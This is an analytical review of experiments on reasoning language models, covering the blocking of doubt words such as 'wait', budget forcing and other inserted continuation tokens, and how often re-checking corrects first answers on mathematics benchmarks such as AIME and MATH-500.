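In *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025) blocked "wait", "hmm", "hold on", "alternatively", "maybe", "however", "but" and "okay" in R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a purely distilled model. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks barely changed, from 43.9% to 44.0%, and responses became 31% shorter. Accuracy fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points on four benchmarks, including both years of the AIME, and rose on the other two.

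The researchers also show that one doubt word can lead to more. They inserted a single "wait" into each of 100 responses that contained none, and the probability of another "wait" over the next 20 positions rose about 100-fold. The starting probability was low because the responses were chosen for not containing the word. If it was 0.01%, for example, it rose to only 1%. Still, preventing one "wait" also makes later ones less likely, so blocking can save many tokens.

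Ding and colleagues argue that such chains trap a model in pointless checking. As evidence, they report that wrong responses contained twice as many of the eight expressions as right ones. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) describes the same pattern in the 1.5B and 7B distilled models on AIME problems. But hard problems could cause both the doubt words and the errors, so the comparison doesn't show that the words do harm.

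The token limit makes the accuracy result harder to interpret. Ding and colleagues stopped every response at 8,192 tokens, and the model's normal responses on AIME 2024 averaged 7,410, so many must have been cut off. Blocking the words reduced the average to 5,694 tokens and cut failures due to excessive reflection or truncation from 86% to 37%. If those percentages are shares of all failures, and accuracy stayed about the same, then blocking mostly turned unfinished answers into finished wrong ones.

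Yu and colleagues set an even tighter limit of 4,096 tokens. They tested the 1.5B and 7B distilled models on AIME 2024 and three larger benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school arithmetic problems), BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (academic questions). Their list of about 30 blocked words includes "wait", "hmm" and "maybe", but also "I", "we", "Let", "Using" and "Consider". Blocking them therefore prevents much more than expressions of doubt, including ordinary steps such as "Let x be the number of apples" or "we get 12".

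They also tested whether blocking other words would have the same effect. One comparison list contained random words such as "near" and "shown", and another contained words that the model used about as often as the doubt words, such as "that" and "which". The table gives accuracy on a single attempt.

| Model | Benchmark | Nothing blocked | Doubt-word list | Equally frequent words | Random words |
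|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7% | 66.0% | 64.9% | 61.5% |
| | MMLU-Pro | 38.7% | 41.5% | 39.4% | 39.0% |
| | AIME 2024 | 21.6% | 23.4% | 20.5% | 20.1% |
| | GSM8K | 91.2% | 89.5% | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 1.5B | BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0% | 28.5% | 27.5% | 25.7% |
| | MMLU-Pro | 7.7% | 8.9% | 8.2% | 8.8% |
| | AIME 2024 | 15.1% | 10.1% | 10.0% | 7.3% |
| | GSM8K | 78.6% | 75.6% | 74.4% | 74.6% |

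Blocking the doubt words gave a better score than blocking either comparison list in every row. Yu and colleagues take this as evidence that the effect is specific to doubt words, but some of it clearly isn't. Blocking "that" and "which" also raised the 7B model's scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, and it lowered the 1.5B model's score on AIME 2024 as much as blocking the doubt words did. A more cautious reading is that these models can do without doubt words more easily than without other common words.

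The results look better for blocking when the model gets several attempts. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model gets right at least once in $k$ attempts. On AIME 2024, blocking raised the 7B model's pass@16 from 48.1% to 58.8%, or about three more problems out of 30. Yu and colleagues reason that if the words were necessary, blocking them should make right answers harder to find over many attempts, but it often made them easier to find. However, varied guessing also raises pass@k. A model that guesses at random on a question with four options has a 99% chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. The AIME result is more convincing than those on multiple-choice questions because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which are harder to guess.

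### Words chosen by "information peaks"

Qian and colleagues report the main result on the other side, and they used a different method to choose which words to block. They looked for the points in a trace where the model's activations carry the most information about the correct answer. For 100 problems from the MATH training set, they recorded the last layer's activations at each token, along with the activations the model produced when given the correct answer. They estimated the mutual information between the two, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other.

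Mutual information is hard to compute for vectors with thousands of dimensions. The researchers used a substitute called the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion, which is higher when two sets of vectors depend on each other more strongly. If $m_t$ is the value at token $t$, and $Q_1$ and $Q_3$ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the values in the trace, then $t$ is a peak when

$$m_t > Q_3 + 1.5\,(Q_3 - Q_1)$$

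If the middle half of the values lies between 1.0 and 1.4, for example, a peak is anything above 2.0. Peaks made up 0.5% to 4.8% of tokens, depending on the model. Qian and colleagues converted the activations at each peak into words by passing them through the model's output layer and taking the most probable token, then counted which tokens came up most often. "So", "Let", "Hmm" and "Okay" were common in most of the distilled models. In QwQ-32B, the frequent tokens included "To", "the", "we" and "Let".

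They support the idea with a bound on the probability of error, $p_e$:

$$p_e \le \frac{1}{2}\Big[H(y) - \sum_{j} I(y; h_j \mid h_{<j})\Big]$$

Here $H(y)$ is the initial uncertainty about the correct answer $y$, and each term in the sum is the information that the activations at step $j$ add to those at earlier steps. The more information a trace accumulates, the lower the bound. However, the bound depends on the total new information across all steps, while the peaks are measured one token at a time, so a peak could largely repeat what earlier activations contained.

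When Qian and colleagues blocked the peak words on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024, accuracy fell substantially, while blocking the same number of other tokens at random made little difference. They ran the models at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token, so if that token is blocked, it picks the next most probable one.

The experiment is good evidence that these models need some of the words on the list. It is much weaker evidence about doubt words, because the list also includes words for drawing conclusions and, by the paper's definition, punctuation and single characters, which the researchers filtered out only for a later experiment. The traces averaged between 490 and 512 tokens, which suggests that the researchers stopped recording at 512. If so, they captured only the opening of a long trace, where a model is setting up the problem and has had little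 to re-check.

Blocking random tokens is also a weak comparison, because a vocabulary contains many tokens that a model would hardly ever write while solving a mathematics problem, and blocking those changes nothing. Yu and colleagues used a stricter comparison, blocking words that are as frequent as the doubt words, and found that blocking the doubt words was not especially damaging relative to these.

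### Why the results differ

The choice of blocked words probably explains most of the conflict with Qian and colleagues. For the later experiment, they published a cleaned list of 15 peak words: "So", "Let", "Hmm", "I", "Okay", "First", "Wait", "But", "Now", "Then", "Since", "Therefore", "If", "Maybe" and "To". Eight of these also appear on the list of Wang and colleagues or that of Yu and colleagues, whose models often did fine without them. The other seven are "So", "First", "Then", "Since", "Therefore", "If" and "To". A model that can't write "So", "If" or "Therefore" may struggle to state an inference at all, which would hurt its accuracy even if doubt words did nothing. This explanation rests on comparing different models and settings. Blocking the two groups of words separately would test it directly.

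Even experiments with the same name can block different words. *ThinkBrake* (2025) uses NoWait as a baseline but blocks eight words instead of 17, leaving out ordinary ones like "any" and "other". The shorter list alone could cause a difference between its results and the original ones.

The token limit can turn a loss in accuracy into a gain. Two of the studies tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024. Wang and colleagues found that blocking lowered its accuracy from 34.67% to 26.67% with a limit of 32,768 tokens, while Yu and colleagues found that it raised accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4% with a limit of 4,096. The model's normal traces averaged 7,755 tokens in the longer test, so a typical one would not fit within the shorter limit. When many traces hit the limit, anything that shortens them helps, and this can hide the harm from losing a useful re-check. But the two studies also blocked different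 words, and the 8-point loss is only 12 answers in 150. Neither group varied the limit while keeping the word list fixed, so the limit is a likely but unproven cause of the difference.

The effect of problem difficulty is harder to isolate. The distilled Qwen3 models lost little on AMC 2023, about 5 points on AIME 2024 and about 15 on AIME 2025. This fits the idea that re-checks matter more on hard problems, but harder problems also have longer traces, so the block forces a different word more often. Ding and colleagues found no such trend across the five difficulty levels of MATH-500, though their shorter limit may have hidden one.

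The small test sets can explain the changes of a few points, up or down, in the larger models, but they don't explain well the losses of 13 to 17 points in three related models. It is unclear whether those losses come from distillation, the models' size or their odd scores when the words weren't blocked. A cleaner test would compare QwQ-32B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They share a base model, but only QwQ had reinforcement learning after its fine-tuning.

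### The word and the re-check

Models replace blocked words, which limits what any of these experiments can show. Qian and colleagues noticed that accuracy sometimes rose again as they blocked more words. When they blocked "Wait", a model might write "But wait" instead, with the lower-case token. Wang and colleagues searched for such variants and blocked them too, but a model can also express the same thought without any listed word. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, a model with the words blocked wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and revised its answer.

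To see how common this was, Yu and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to sort responses by whether they contained a re-check. Blocking the tokens left many of the 7B model's re-checks in place. They also tried telling the model to use formal language and avoid the listed words, which sometimes made "wait" more frequent. On GSM8K, however, this instruction removed re-checks from most of the 7B model's responses that had contained them, while blocking the tokens removed almost none.

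Accuracy on GSM8K was 91.2% normally, 89.5% with the tokens blocked and 87.7% with the instruction. Accuracy fell more with the instruction, which removed the re-checks. This suggests that re-checking helps accuracy more than the words that introduce it, but only weakly, because the instruction also changed the model's whole style of writing. The sorting may also be unreliable. When Kou and colleagues compared two automated judges with human labels on a similar task, one judge's labels showed revisions becoming rarer over a model's training, while the human labels showed them becoming more common.

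If accuracy holds steady when a word is blocked, that shows the model can do without the word, but the re-checks may still be essential. To find out whether a loss of accuracy came from missing re-checks or from awkward text, researchers would have to read what the model wrote in place of the word.

Even a perfect result from blocking "Wait" would not show what the word does when the model is free to write it. In the invented example, "Wait" led to a re-check 80% of the time, and "But" took over part of that role once "Wait" was blocked. Such a backup can keep accuracy steady even if "Wait" had been starting most of the re-checks. Kou and colleagues blocked the word more selectively, only after steps where the model's entropy was low and a re-check seemed least necessary. They tested this on four models, and it did not meet the success criteria they had set in advance.

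## What happens when "Wait" is inserted

Researchers can also test a doubt word by adding it where the model would not have written it. When they add "Wait" after a planted mistake, models correct the mistake more often. On ordinary problems, models mostly keep their original answer. Accuracy sometimes rises, but usually only slightly, and researchers have rarely separated the effect of the word from the effect of writing more.

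### Budget forcing

In January 2025, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, introduced budget forcing, now the standard way of inserting "Wait". A reasoning model ends its trace by writing a special end-of-thinking token and then gives its answer. Budget forcing intervenes at that token:

1. The model writes its trace until it is about to produce the end-of-thinking token.
2. The software blocks the token, appends "Wait" and lets the model continue.
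3. The software repeats step 2 whenever the model tries to stop, up to a chosen number of times, and then lets it answer.
4. If the trace reaches a token limit first, the software inserts the end-of-thinking token itself, and the model has to answer with what it has.

In the researchers' example, a model counts the letter r in "raspberry", finds two and tries to stop. When "Wait" is inserted, it rereads the question, spells the word out again and finds three.

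The model was s1-32B, which the researchers distilled from Google's Gemini by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on Gemini's reasoning traces for 1,000 difficult questions. Only about 54% of the traces reached the right answer according to an automatic grader, but the researchers kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn the process of reasoning.

Budget forcing raised the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 to 17 correct answers out of 30. The gain levelled off at six insertions, and blocking the end-of-thinking token too often could send the model into repetitive loops. A difference of two answers could easily be due to chance. When Muennighoff and colleagues compared two differently trained versions of the model that scored 50.0% and 53.3% on the same test, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −13.3 to +20.0 percentage points.

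### The word, the extra text and the extra attempt

A gain after "Wait" has three possible explanations. One is that the word prompts what the model has learned to write after it, often a re-check.

Another is extra computation. Every additional token gives the model more working to build on, whatever word comes first.

The model may also benefit from another attempt, but only if something selects the better answer. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The chance stays at 40% if the second attempt replaces the first, but rises to 64% if a perfect judge picks between the two. A model that continues its own trace can compare its two answers, but it may pick the wrong one.

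Muennighoff and colleagues partly separated these explanations by forcing s1-32B to continue twice, with different strings or with none.

| Forced continuation | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| **Twice, nothing appended** | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| **Twice, "Alternatively"** | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| **Twice, "Hmm"** | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
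| **Twice, "Wait"** | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

"Wait" beat "Hmm" by a single AIME problem, so the table gives no real reason to prefer either. Without a string, the model solved 14 fewer MATH-500 problems and 9 fewer GPQA-Diamond questions than with "Wait". Preventing the model from stopping didn't help by itself, which counts against extra computation as the whole explanation. However, the researchers did not match the lengths of the continuations, and a model that has finished its reasoning may write something odd when it can't stop and has no word to start from. All three strings also signal doubt or a change of direction. Testing a neutral word such as "Next" would have shown whether the doubt mattered.

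### A token with no dictionary meaning

In *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling*, Ringel, Tolochinsky and Romano (2025) tested whether a made-up token could do better than "Wait". They added one new token to three distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1 and used reinforcement learning to train only its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token to the model. The embedding started as a copy of the one for "Wait", and training rewarded right answers in the required format.

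They then forced each model to continue up to three times with a limit of 9,216 tokens. Besides the new token and the three strings from s1, they tried the instruction "Critique your previous step and try again". The GSM8K results are for a corrected version of the test.

| Model | Benchmark | No insertion | "Alternatively" | "Hmm" | "Wait" | Instruction | Trained token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
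| Qwen-1.5B | GSM8K | 78.1% | 78.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 76.1% | 83.7% |
| | AIME 2024 | 23.9% | 23.5% | 24.5% | 23.9% | 23.1% | 24.1% |
| Qwen-7B | GSM8K | 88.8% | 89.3% | 91.2% | 91.7% | 88.9% | 94.9% |
| | AIME 2024 | 46.1% | 46.5% | 47.2% | 47.2% | 46.4% | 46.8% |
| Llama-8B | GSM8K | 78.4% | 79.8% | 85.2% | 84.9% | 77.8% | 93.8% |
| | AIME 2024 | 35.7% | 36.9% | 38.2% | 38.4% | 35.7% | 41.3% |

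On GSM8K, "Wait" and "Hmm" helped more than "Alternatively", and the instruction either had no effect or made results worse. The instruction states most plainly what the model should do, so the literal meaning of the inserted text can't be what matters most. Familiarity is a likelier explanation, because these models learned from traces in which "Wait" often comes before a re-check and commands are unusual.

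The trained token had no dictionary meaning, but the words that most often followed it began a re-check. In one trace, a model had calculated that an egg farmer earns $7,938 a week. After the token, it wrote "no, let me try that again" and reached the right answer, $294.

The token also led to longer traces, so its advantage over "Wait" may be partly due to extra computation. Ringel and colleagues note that the advantage held among traces of similar length. This is weak evidence, because traces of 4,000 tokens, for example, may come from different problems depending on which token was inserted. On AIME 2024, the two Qwen models gained almost nothing from any insertion. Their traces were already long there, which left less room to add text within the limit.

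The grading method can reverse the result. The 1.5B model often failed to put its final answer in the required box, and it failed more often after three insertions of "Wait". When only boxed answers counted on GSM8K, "Wait" lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 62.9%. When a second language model also judged the unboxed answers, "Wait" raised accuracy from 78.1% to 80.1%. The trained token looked much better under the strict grading because its training had led the model to box its answers.

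### Repeating the insertion

s1's results are often shown as a curve in which accuracy rises with the number of tokens. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, showed that most of the rise comes from the other half of budget forcing, which cuts traces off. A model that has to answer after 500 tokens does badly, and it improves as the limit approaches the length it would have written anyway. Wu found the same kind of curve in models with no training on reasoning traces. The part of the curve that belongs to "Wait" is the short stretch beyond the model's natural stopping point.

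s1-32B's accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth because the model kept changing its answer to a single problem. Its answers could also change without affecting the score. With one "Wait" it solved one of two particular problems, and with two it solved only the other.

Wu also added "Wait" twice to the responses of four other models, and averaged the results over repeated runs of AIME 2024.

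| Model | Accuracy, no insertion → two insertions | Answers changed by first "Wait" | Answers changed by second "Wait" | Second response identical to first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 28.3% → 30.0% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 86.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 13.3% → 15.6% | 14.4% | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 15.6% → 18.9% | 30.0% | 18.0% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 77.8% → 77.8% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 55.6% |

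The last column compares what the model wrote after the second "Wait" with what it wrote after the first, and counts only word-for-word repeats. DeepSeek-V3 often wrote a phrase like "Let's re-check this" and then copied out its previous solution, which is a clear case of a doubt phrase without a re-check. Raising the sampling temperature to nearly 2 made the copying rarer but lowered the accuracy of three of the four models.

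DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B is the only one of these four models that writes long reasoning traces by default, and adding one "Wait" changed about one in 90 of its answers. However, Wu gave each model the whole conversation again with "Wait" added after the finished response, whereas budget forcing inserts it inside an open trace. A model may be less likely to revise an answer it has already given.

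How a model responds to repeated insertions also depends on its training. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, trained models to make progress throughout a trace. They divided traces into episodes, stretches of reasoning that end where the model writes a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Let $J_j$ be the model's chance of a right answer if it has to stop after episode $j$. The progress made in that episode is then

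$$r_j = J_j - J_{j-1}$$

An episode that raises the chance from 30% to 50% earns a bonus of 0.2, and one that leaves it unchanged earns none. The method addresses a problem with outcome-based RL, which credits useful and useless steps alike.

Qu and colleagues then forced models to continue two, four, six or eight times, rotating "Wait" with "Alternatively", "But hold on" and "But wait" to avoid loops. A 7B model they had trained for progress improved with two, four and six continuations, then dipped at eight. The same base model, fine-tuned only on its own successful traces, got worse throughout. But in a second comparison, of 1.5B models, training for progress made no clear difference to how the models responded. So training can determine whether continuations help or hurt, but rewarding progress doesn't reliably make them help.

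### When training has shortened the reasoning

A more recent experiment tested whether "Wait" could bring back long reasoning that training had removed. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on mathematics with outcome-based RL and a limit of about 4,000 tokens per attempt. An attempt that reached the limit without an answer earned no reward.

On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the trained model beat the original by 34.8 points with a limit of 4,000 tokens but was 30.2 points worse with a limit of 64,000. The original model used about 27,000 tokens on average and kept improving, while the trained one still stopped after about 5,000. Zavidnyi and colleagues call this budget internalization, because the model behaves as if the training limit still applied.

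They then deleted the trained model's end-of-thinking token and answer, appended "Wait" and let the model continue the trace, repeating this up to four times. With the 64,000-token limit, this had no net effect on AIME accuracy. Accuracy rose by 2.7 points on GPQA-Diamond and by 5.0 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. With a 4,000-token limit, AIME accuracy fell by 36.1 points, presumably because the model lost a finished answer and then ran out of tokens before giving another.

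Zavidnyi and colleagues conclude that training had compressed the model's reasoning and not merely taught it to stop early, but the experiment supports a narrower conclusion. Inserting "Wait" four times added only about 2,600 to 2,700 tokens, roughly an eighth of the gap in reasoning length between the trained model and the original. Because the insertions did not restore long reasoning, the experiment can't show whether long reasoning would have restored the accuracy.

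Forcing the model to stop reasoning worked better than inserting "Wait". With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the original model rarely finished, and its accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose by 56.2 points when the researchers closed the trace and asked for an answer. In many cases it could evidently have answered correctly but kept reasoning.

### Traces with planted mistakes

The strongest evidence that inserting "Wait" can cause a correction comes from Essential AI's *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), which measured how often models recovered when given reasoning traces that were already wrong. The researchers took correct solutions, had a stronger model introduce small arithmetic or logical errors that led to a wrong answer, and appended "Wait,". They tested 40 saved versions of OLMo-2, with 7, 13 or 32 billion parameters, from different points in pretraining. None had gone through fine-tuning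 or reinforcement learning for reasoning.

In some recoveries, the model acknowledged and addressed the mistake in its text, which the researchers call explicit reflection. For example, a 7B model early in its pretraining continued one trace with "Wait, we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8." In implicit reflection, the model reaches the right answer without mentioning the mistake.

To isolate the effect of the word, they compared three versions of the same faulty traces on grade-school mathematics problems. One had nothing appended, one had "Wait," and one had "Wait, I made a mistake". Models recovered least often with nothing appended and most often with the full admission. Accuracy with "Wait," fell in between, and it closely followed this formula:

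$$\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}} = e_{\text{Wait}} \cdot \text{acc}_{B} + (1 - e_{\text{Wait}}) \cdot \text{i\_acc}_{A}$$

The terms are:

- $\text{acc}_{\text{Wait}}$ is the share of problems that the model gets right when "Wait," follows the faulty trace.
- $e_{\text{Wait}}$ is the share of responses after "Wait," in which the model explicitly acknowledges the mistake.
- $\text{acc}_{B}$ is the accuracy when the trace continues with "Wait, I made a mistake".
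- $\text{i\_acc}_{A}$ is the implicit accuracy with nothing appended, which is the share of problems that the model gets right without mentioning a mistake.

Suppose a model recovers 70% of the time after the full admission and 20% of the time, always implicitly, with nothing appended. If it acknowledges the mistake in 60% of its responses to "Wait,", the formula predicts an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 50%. If it does so in only 20% of them, the prediction is 30%. (These numbers are invented.)

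On this account, "Wait," gives the model a chance to detect the mistake. If the model detects it, it performs about as well as if the text had stated that there was a mistake; otherwise, the word has little effect. More pretraining made models detect mistakes more often, so the word became more useful.

The faulty traces were the same in all three versions, so the inserted text must have caused the difference in accuracy. The wording evidently mattered too, since adding "I made a mistake" after the same opening word raised accuracy further. The formula is less certain than the causal result. Its first term depends on an automatic classifier that found only 71% of the explicit reflections humans had labeled on grade-school problems. Mistakes that a model notices may also be easier to fix, which would affect the match.

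The main limitation is that every trace was wrong, so a word that made the model abandon its answer for any reason could only help. In ordinary use, many of the answers that "Wait" interrupts are right, and the experiment doesn't show how often it would lead a model to abandon one of those.

Models also had more trouble correcting their own mistakes than planted ones. Essential AI tested each of the 40 versions on six datasets, making 240 combinations. Models corrected at least one planted mistake in 231 combinations, but at least one of their own in only 154. Part of the gap comes from the choice of questions, since the test of models' own mistakes used only questions that every version of the same size had got wrong.

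### Changing course unprompted and when told to

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, whose search for "aha moments" turned up very few, studied traces in which the first answer could be right or wrong. A language model, GPT-4o, labelled each trace according to whether it changed strategy partway through. It considered only traces that contained a suitable cue, and a bare "Wait" was not enough without a change of plan. The table gives results for the models that they trained.

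| Model | Task | Traces with a change of strategy | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Cryptic crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| | MATH-500 | 2.7% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| | Sliding-block puzzles | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |

Overall, the 1.5B model's accuracy was 2.6% when it changed strategy and 16.4% when it didn't. This comparison exaggerates the difference because about five in six of the changes came from the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved either way.

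Problem difficulty also explains much of the gap on MATH-500. When d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compared attempts at the same problem and adjusted for temperature, the gap shrank from 18 points to about 8. The remaining gap doesn't show that changing strategy does harm, because a model may change strategy when an attempt is already going badly. On the crosswords, traces with a change of strategy were more accurate, but after the same adjustment the difference could easily have been due to chance.

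The researchers next asked whether changing strategy helps when a model is uncertain. They averaged the entropy over each response and labelled the top fifth for each task as high-entropy. Among high-entropy responses on MATH-500, accuracy was still 7.4 points lower when the model changed strategy, though this difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Among the other MATH-500 responses, accuracy was 22.9 points lower when the model changed strategy.

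They then triggered reconsideration themselves, using the "Wait, we need to reconsider" line to prompt a second attempt from the 1.5B model. Its MATH-500 score across all responses rose by 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The researchers report larger gains in the high-entropy group, which suggests using entropy to request reconsideration only when the first attempt was uncertain. Uncertain attempts are probably also wrong more often, so there is more for a second attempt to fix.

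### Whether a second attempt would have been enough

Retrying each problem from scratch would probably not explain the gain on MATH-500. At temperature 0, the model would give the same answer. At higher temperatures, some answers would change, but on average as many would go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, because both attempts have the same chance of success.

The crossword results look almost like that. The second attempt corrected 5,380 wrong answers and made 5,004 right ones wrong, for a net gain of 0.45 points. On MATH-500 it corrected 50,574 and made 23,500 wrong, an imbalance far too large to be due to chance, so something about the second prompt helped.

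"Wait" may not have caused the change, because the line also asked for step-by-step thinking. To isolate the word's effect, the researchers would need a second attempt with that instruction but without "Wait".

The changes on MATH-500 also look different as rates. Let $p$ be the accuracy of the first attempt, $f$ the share of wrong answers that become right, and $g$ the share of right answers that become wrong. The net gain is

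$$\Delta = (1 - p)\,f - p\,g$$

The published counts imply that $f$ and $g$ were both about 23%, so the line made the model give up right answers at about the same rate as it fixed wrong ones. Accuracy rose because the model had started with about twice as many wrong answers as right ones. At the same rates, a model that started with 80% accuracy would lose about 14 percentage points.

Stronger models probably give up right answers less easily. Wu's results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B suggest that they hardly change their answers. But a gain in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that is wrong two-thirds of the time is a poor guide to the same prompt's effect on a model that is usually right.

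### Matching the amount of computation

Inserting "Wait" makes the model use more tokens, so a fair test compares it with other ways of using those tokens. The usual alternative is majority voting, in which the model answers the problem several times and the most common answer is chosen. Muennighoff and colleagues report that voting could not match s1-32B even with 64 attempts per problem. But they ran the voting on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the model before they fine-tuned it on reasoning traces to produce s1-32B. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of budget forcing with the effect of the fine-tuning.

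Qu and colleagues made a better-matched comparison with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They collected four traces for each of 40 competition problems and divided them into episodes. After every five episodes, they stopped the model with a note that time was up and had it answer eight times from that point. They could then compare letting the model reason for more episodes with stopping it earlier and taking a vote among several answers, using the same amount of computation for each.

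In short traces of six to ten episodes, accuracy rose with each group of episodes, and it rose faster than it did with voting. In traces of 41 to 45 episodes, accuracy stopped rising and sometimes fell as the model kept reasoning, and voting after fewer episodes did better. The model had enough information to do better at that point, but didn't use it as it continued reasoning.

Here the model wrote "Wait" and its other cues unprompted, so the result applies only indirectly to inserted words. The longest traces also tend to come from the hardest problems, where any method may make little progress. Still, the result makes it unlikely that extra computation alone explains large gains late in a trace, because the same amount of computation helped more when the model used it to generate separate answers.

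No experiment described here separates all three explanations. That would require using one model and one set of stopping points to compare continuations of equal length after "Wait", after a neutral word such as "Next", and after no added word. If "Wait" produced better answers than "Next", the difference would be due to the word itself. If both did equally well and improved on the original answers, the improvement would be due to the extra text. Comparing these results with a vote among separate attempts that used the same total number of tokens would then show whether continuing the trace was a better use of those tokens.

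## How often a re-check changes the answer

Reasoning models often re-check an answer after writing it down, but they rarely change it. Most first answers are right, so most re-checks have nothing to correct. Re-checking still removes between about 30% and 67% of the errors in first answers on easier competition problems, but at most 10% on harder ones.

### From the first answer to the last

Kang and colleagues collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. The problems came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC, MATH-500 and Olympiad Bench (675 olympiad-level problems).

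To find the answers within a trace, the researchers numbered its lines and had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, list every line that stated an answer, without judging whether it was right. A line counted even if it was phrased as a question ("So the answer is 5?") or still needed a trivial last step, such as reducing a fraction. Human annotators accepted about 94% of a sample of 426 extracted answers.

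A re-check here means the text between one answer and the next. It can confirm the previous answer (right or wrong), correct a wrong answer, replace a right answer with a wrong one, or replace one wrong answer with another. In all eight models, over 90% of re-checks confirmed the previous answer, and in most of them, less than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens, but final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first answers.

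### Counting errors instead of re-checks

The 2% figure understates how useful re-checking is, because one trace can contain many re-checks but needs at most one correction. Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 traces contained an average of 6.94 answers each, so the 500 traces contained about 3,000 re-checks. The first answer was wrong on 39 problems, and the final answer was wrong on 13. That two-thirds drop in errors could have come from as few as 26 corrections, which is under 1% of the re-checks.

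The same calculation works for the other models. The table shows how much the number of errors fell between the first and final answers, after subtracting right answers that became wrong.

| Model | MATH-500, first → final | Fall in errors | AIME 2025, first → final | Fall in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 95.2% → 98.4% | 67% | 85.8% → 86.2% | 3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92.2% → 97.4% | 67% | 67.9% → 70.8% | 9% |
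| Magistral-Small | 94.0% → 97.0% | 50% | 70.4% → 72.9% | 8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 90.9% → 93.9% | 33% | 74.5% → 77.0% | 10% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 85.2% → 90.8% | 38% | 33.8% → 35.4% | 2% |

Re-checking helps least, and is less common, on the problems that models most often get wrong. Qwen3-8B produced 3.72 answers per trace on AIME 2025 and Magistral-Small 4.00, compared with 9.32 on MATH-500. Kang and colleagues conclude that models don't adjust their re-checking to the difficulty of the task.

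Some of the apparent corrections may be extraction errors. If the extractor misreads a first answer, the model will seem to have made an error and later fixed it. The gaps on MATH-500 are no larger than the extractor's error rate of about 6%.

The researchers' early-stopping experiment gives a second estimate. They trained a small model to recognise sentences that state an answer, and used it to end Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first one. On MATH-500, this halved the length of the traces but lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 94.4%, more than doubling the error rate. Across the five datasets, accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9% and token use fell by 29.9%. The researchers then added a classifier that read only the problem and predicted whether re-checking would help. When it predicted that re-checking would help, the model could continue to its third answer. This raised accuracy to 81.8%, with 24.5%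 fewer tokens than without early stopping.

These losses are also only a rough measure of what re-checking contributes. On AIME 2025, stopping lowered the score by 5.8 points, twice the gap between first and final answers, so the small model probably ended some traces before they reached an answer.

### Why a re-check can miss an error

*FoE* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that re-checking does more harm than good. It compared the first solution in a trace with the later ones, using Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025. Excluding cases in which both were right, the later solutions led from a right answer to a wrong one in 15.5% of cases and from a wrong answer to a right one in 5.4%. Kang and colleagues, however, found a net gain of 2.9 points for the same model and benchmark. The results may conflict because the two groups compared different things, since a model can write a flawed alternative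 solution and still return to its first answer at the end.

Re-checks often repeat the reasoning they are supposed to test. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), a QwQ model corrected none of its wrong answers after stating them and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Most of the checking repeated earlier reasoning.

*When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) tested how strongly existing text influences a check. The researchers gave Qwen3-14B a reasoning trace that conflicted with the current evidence and told it to check the trace and follow the evidence if the two disagreed. The model still followed the trace in 73.6% of conflicts, about as often as without the instruction (72.2%). When it reasoned again from the evidence, with the old trace presented as notes that might be wrong, it followed the evidence in 86.6% of conflicts. A model that confirms its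 answer may therefore only be following what it has already written.

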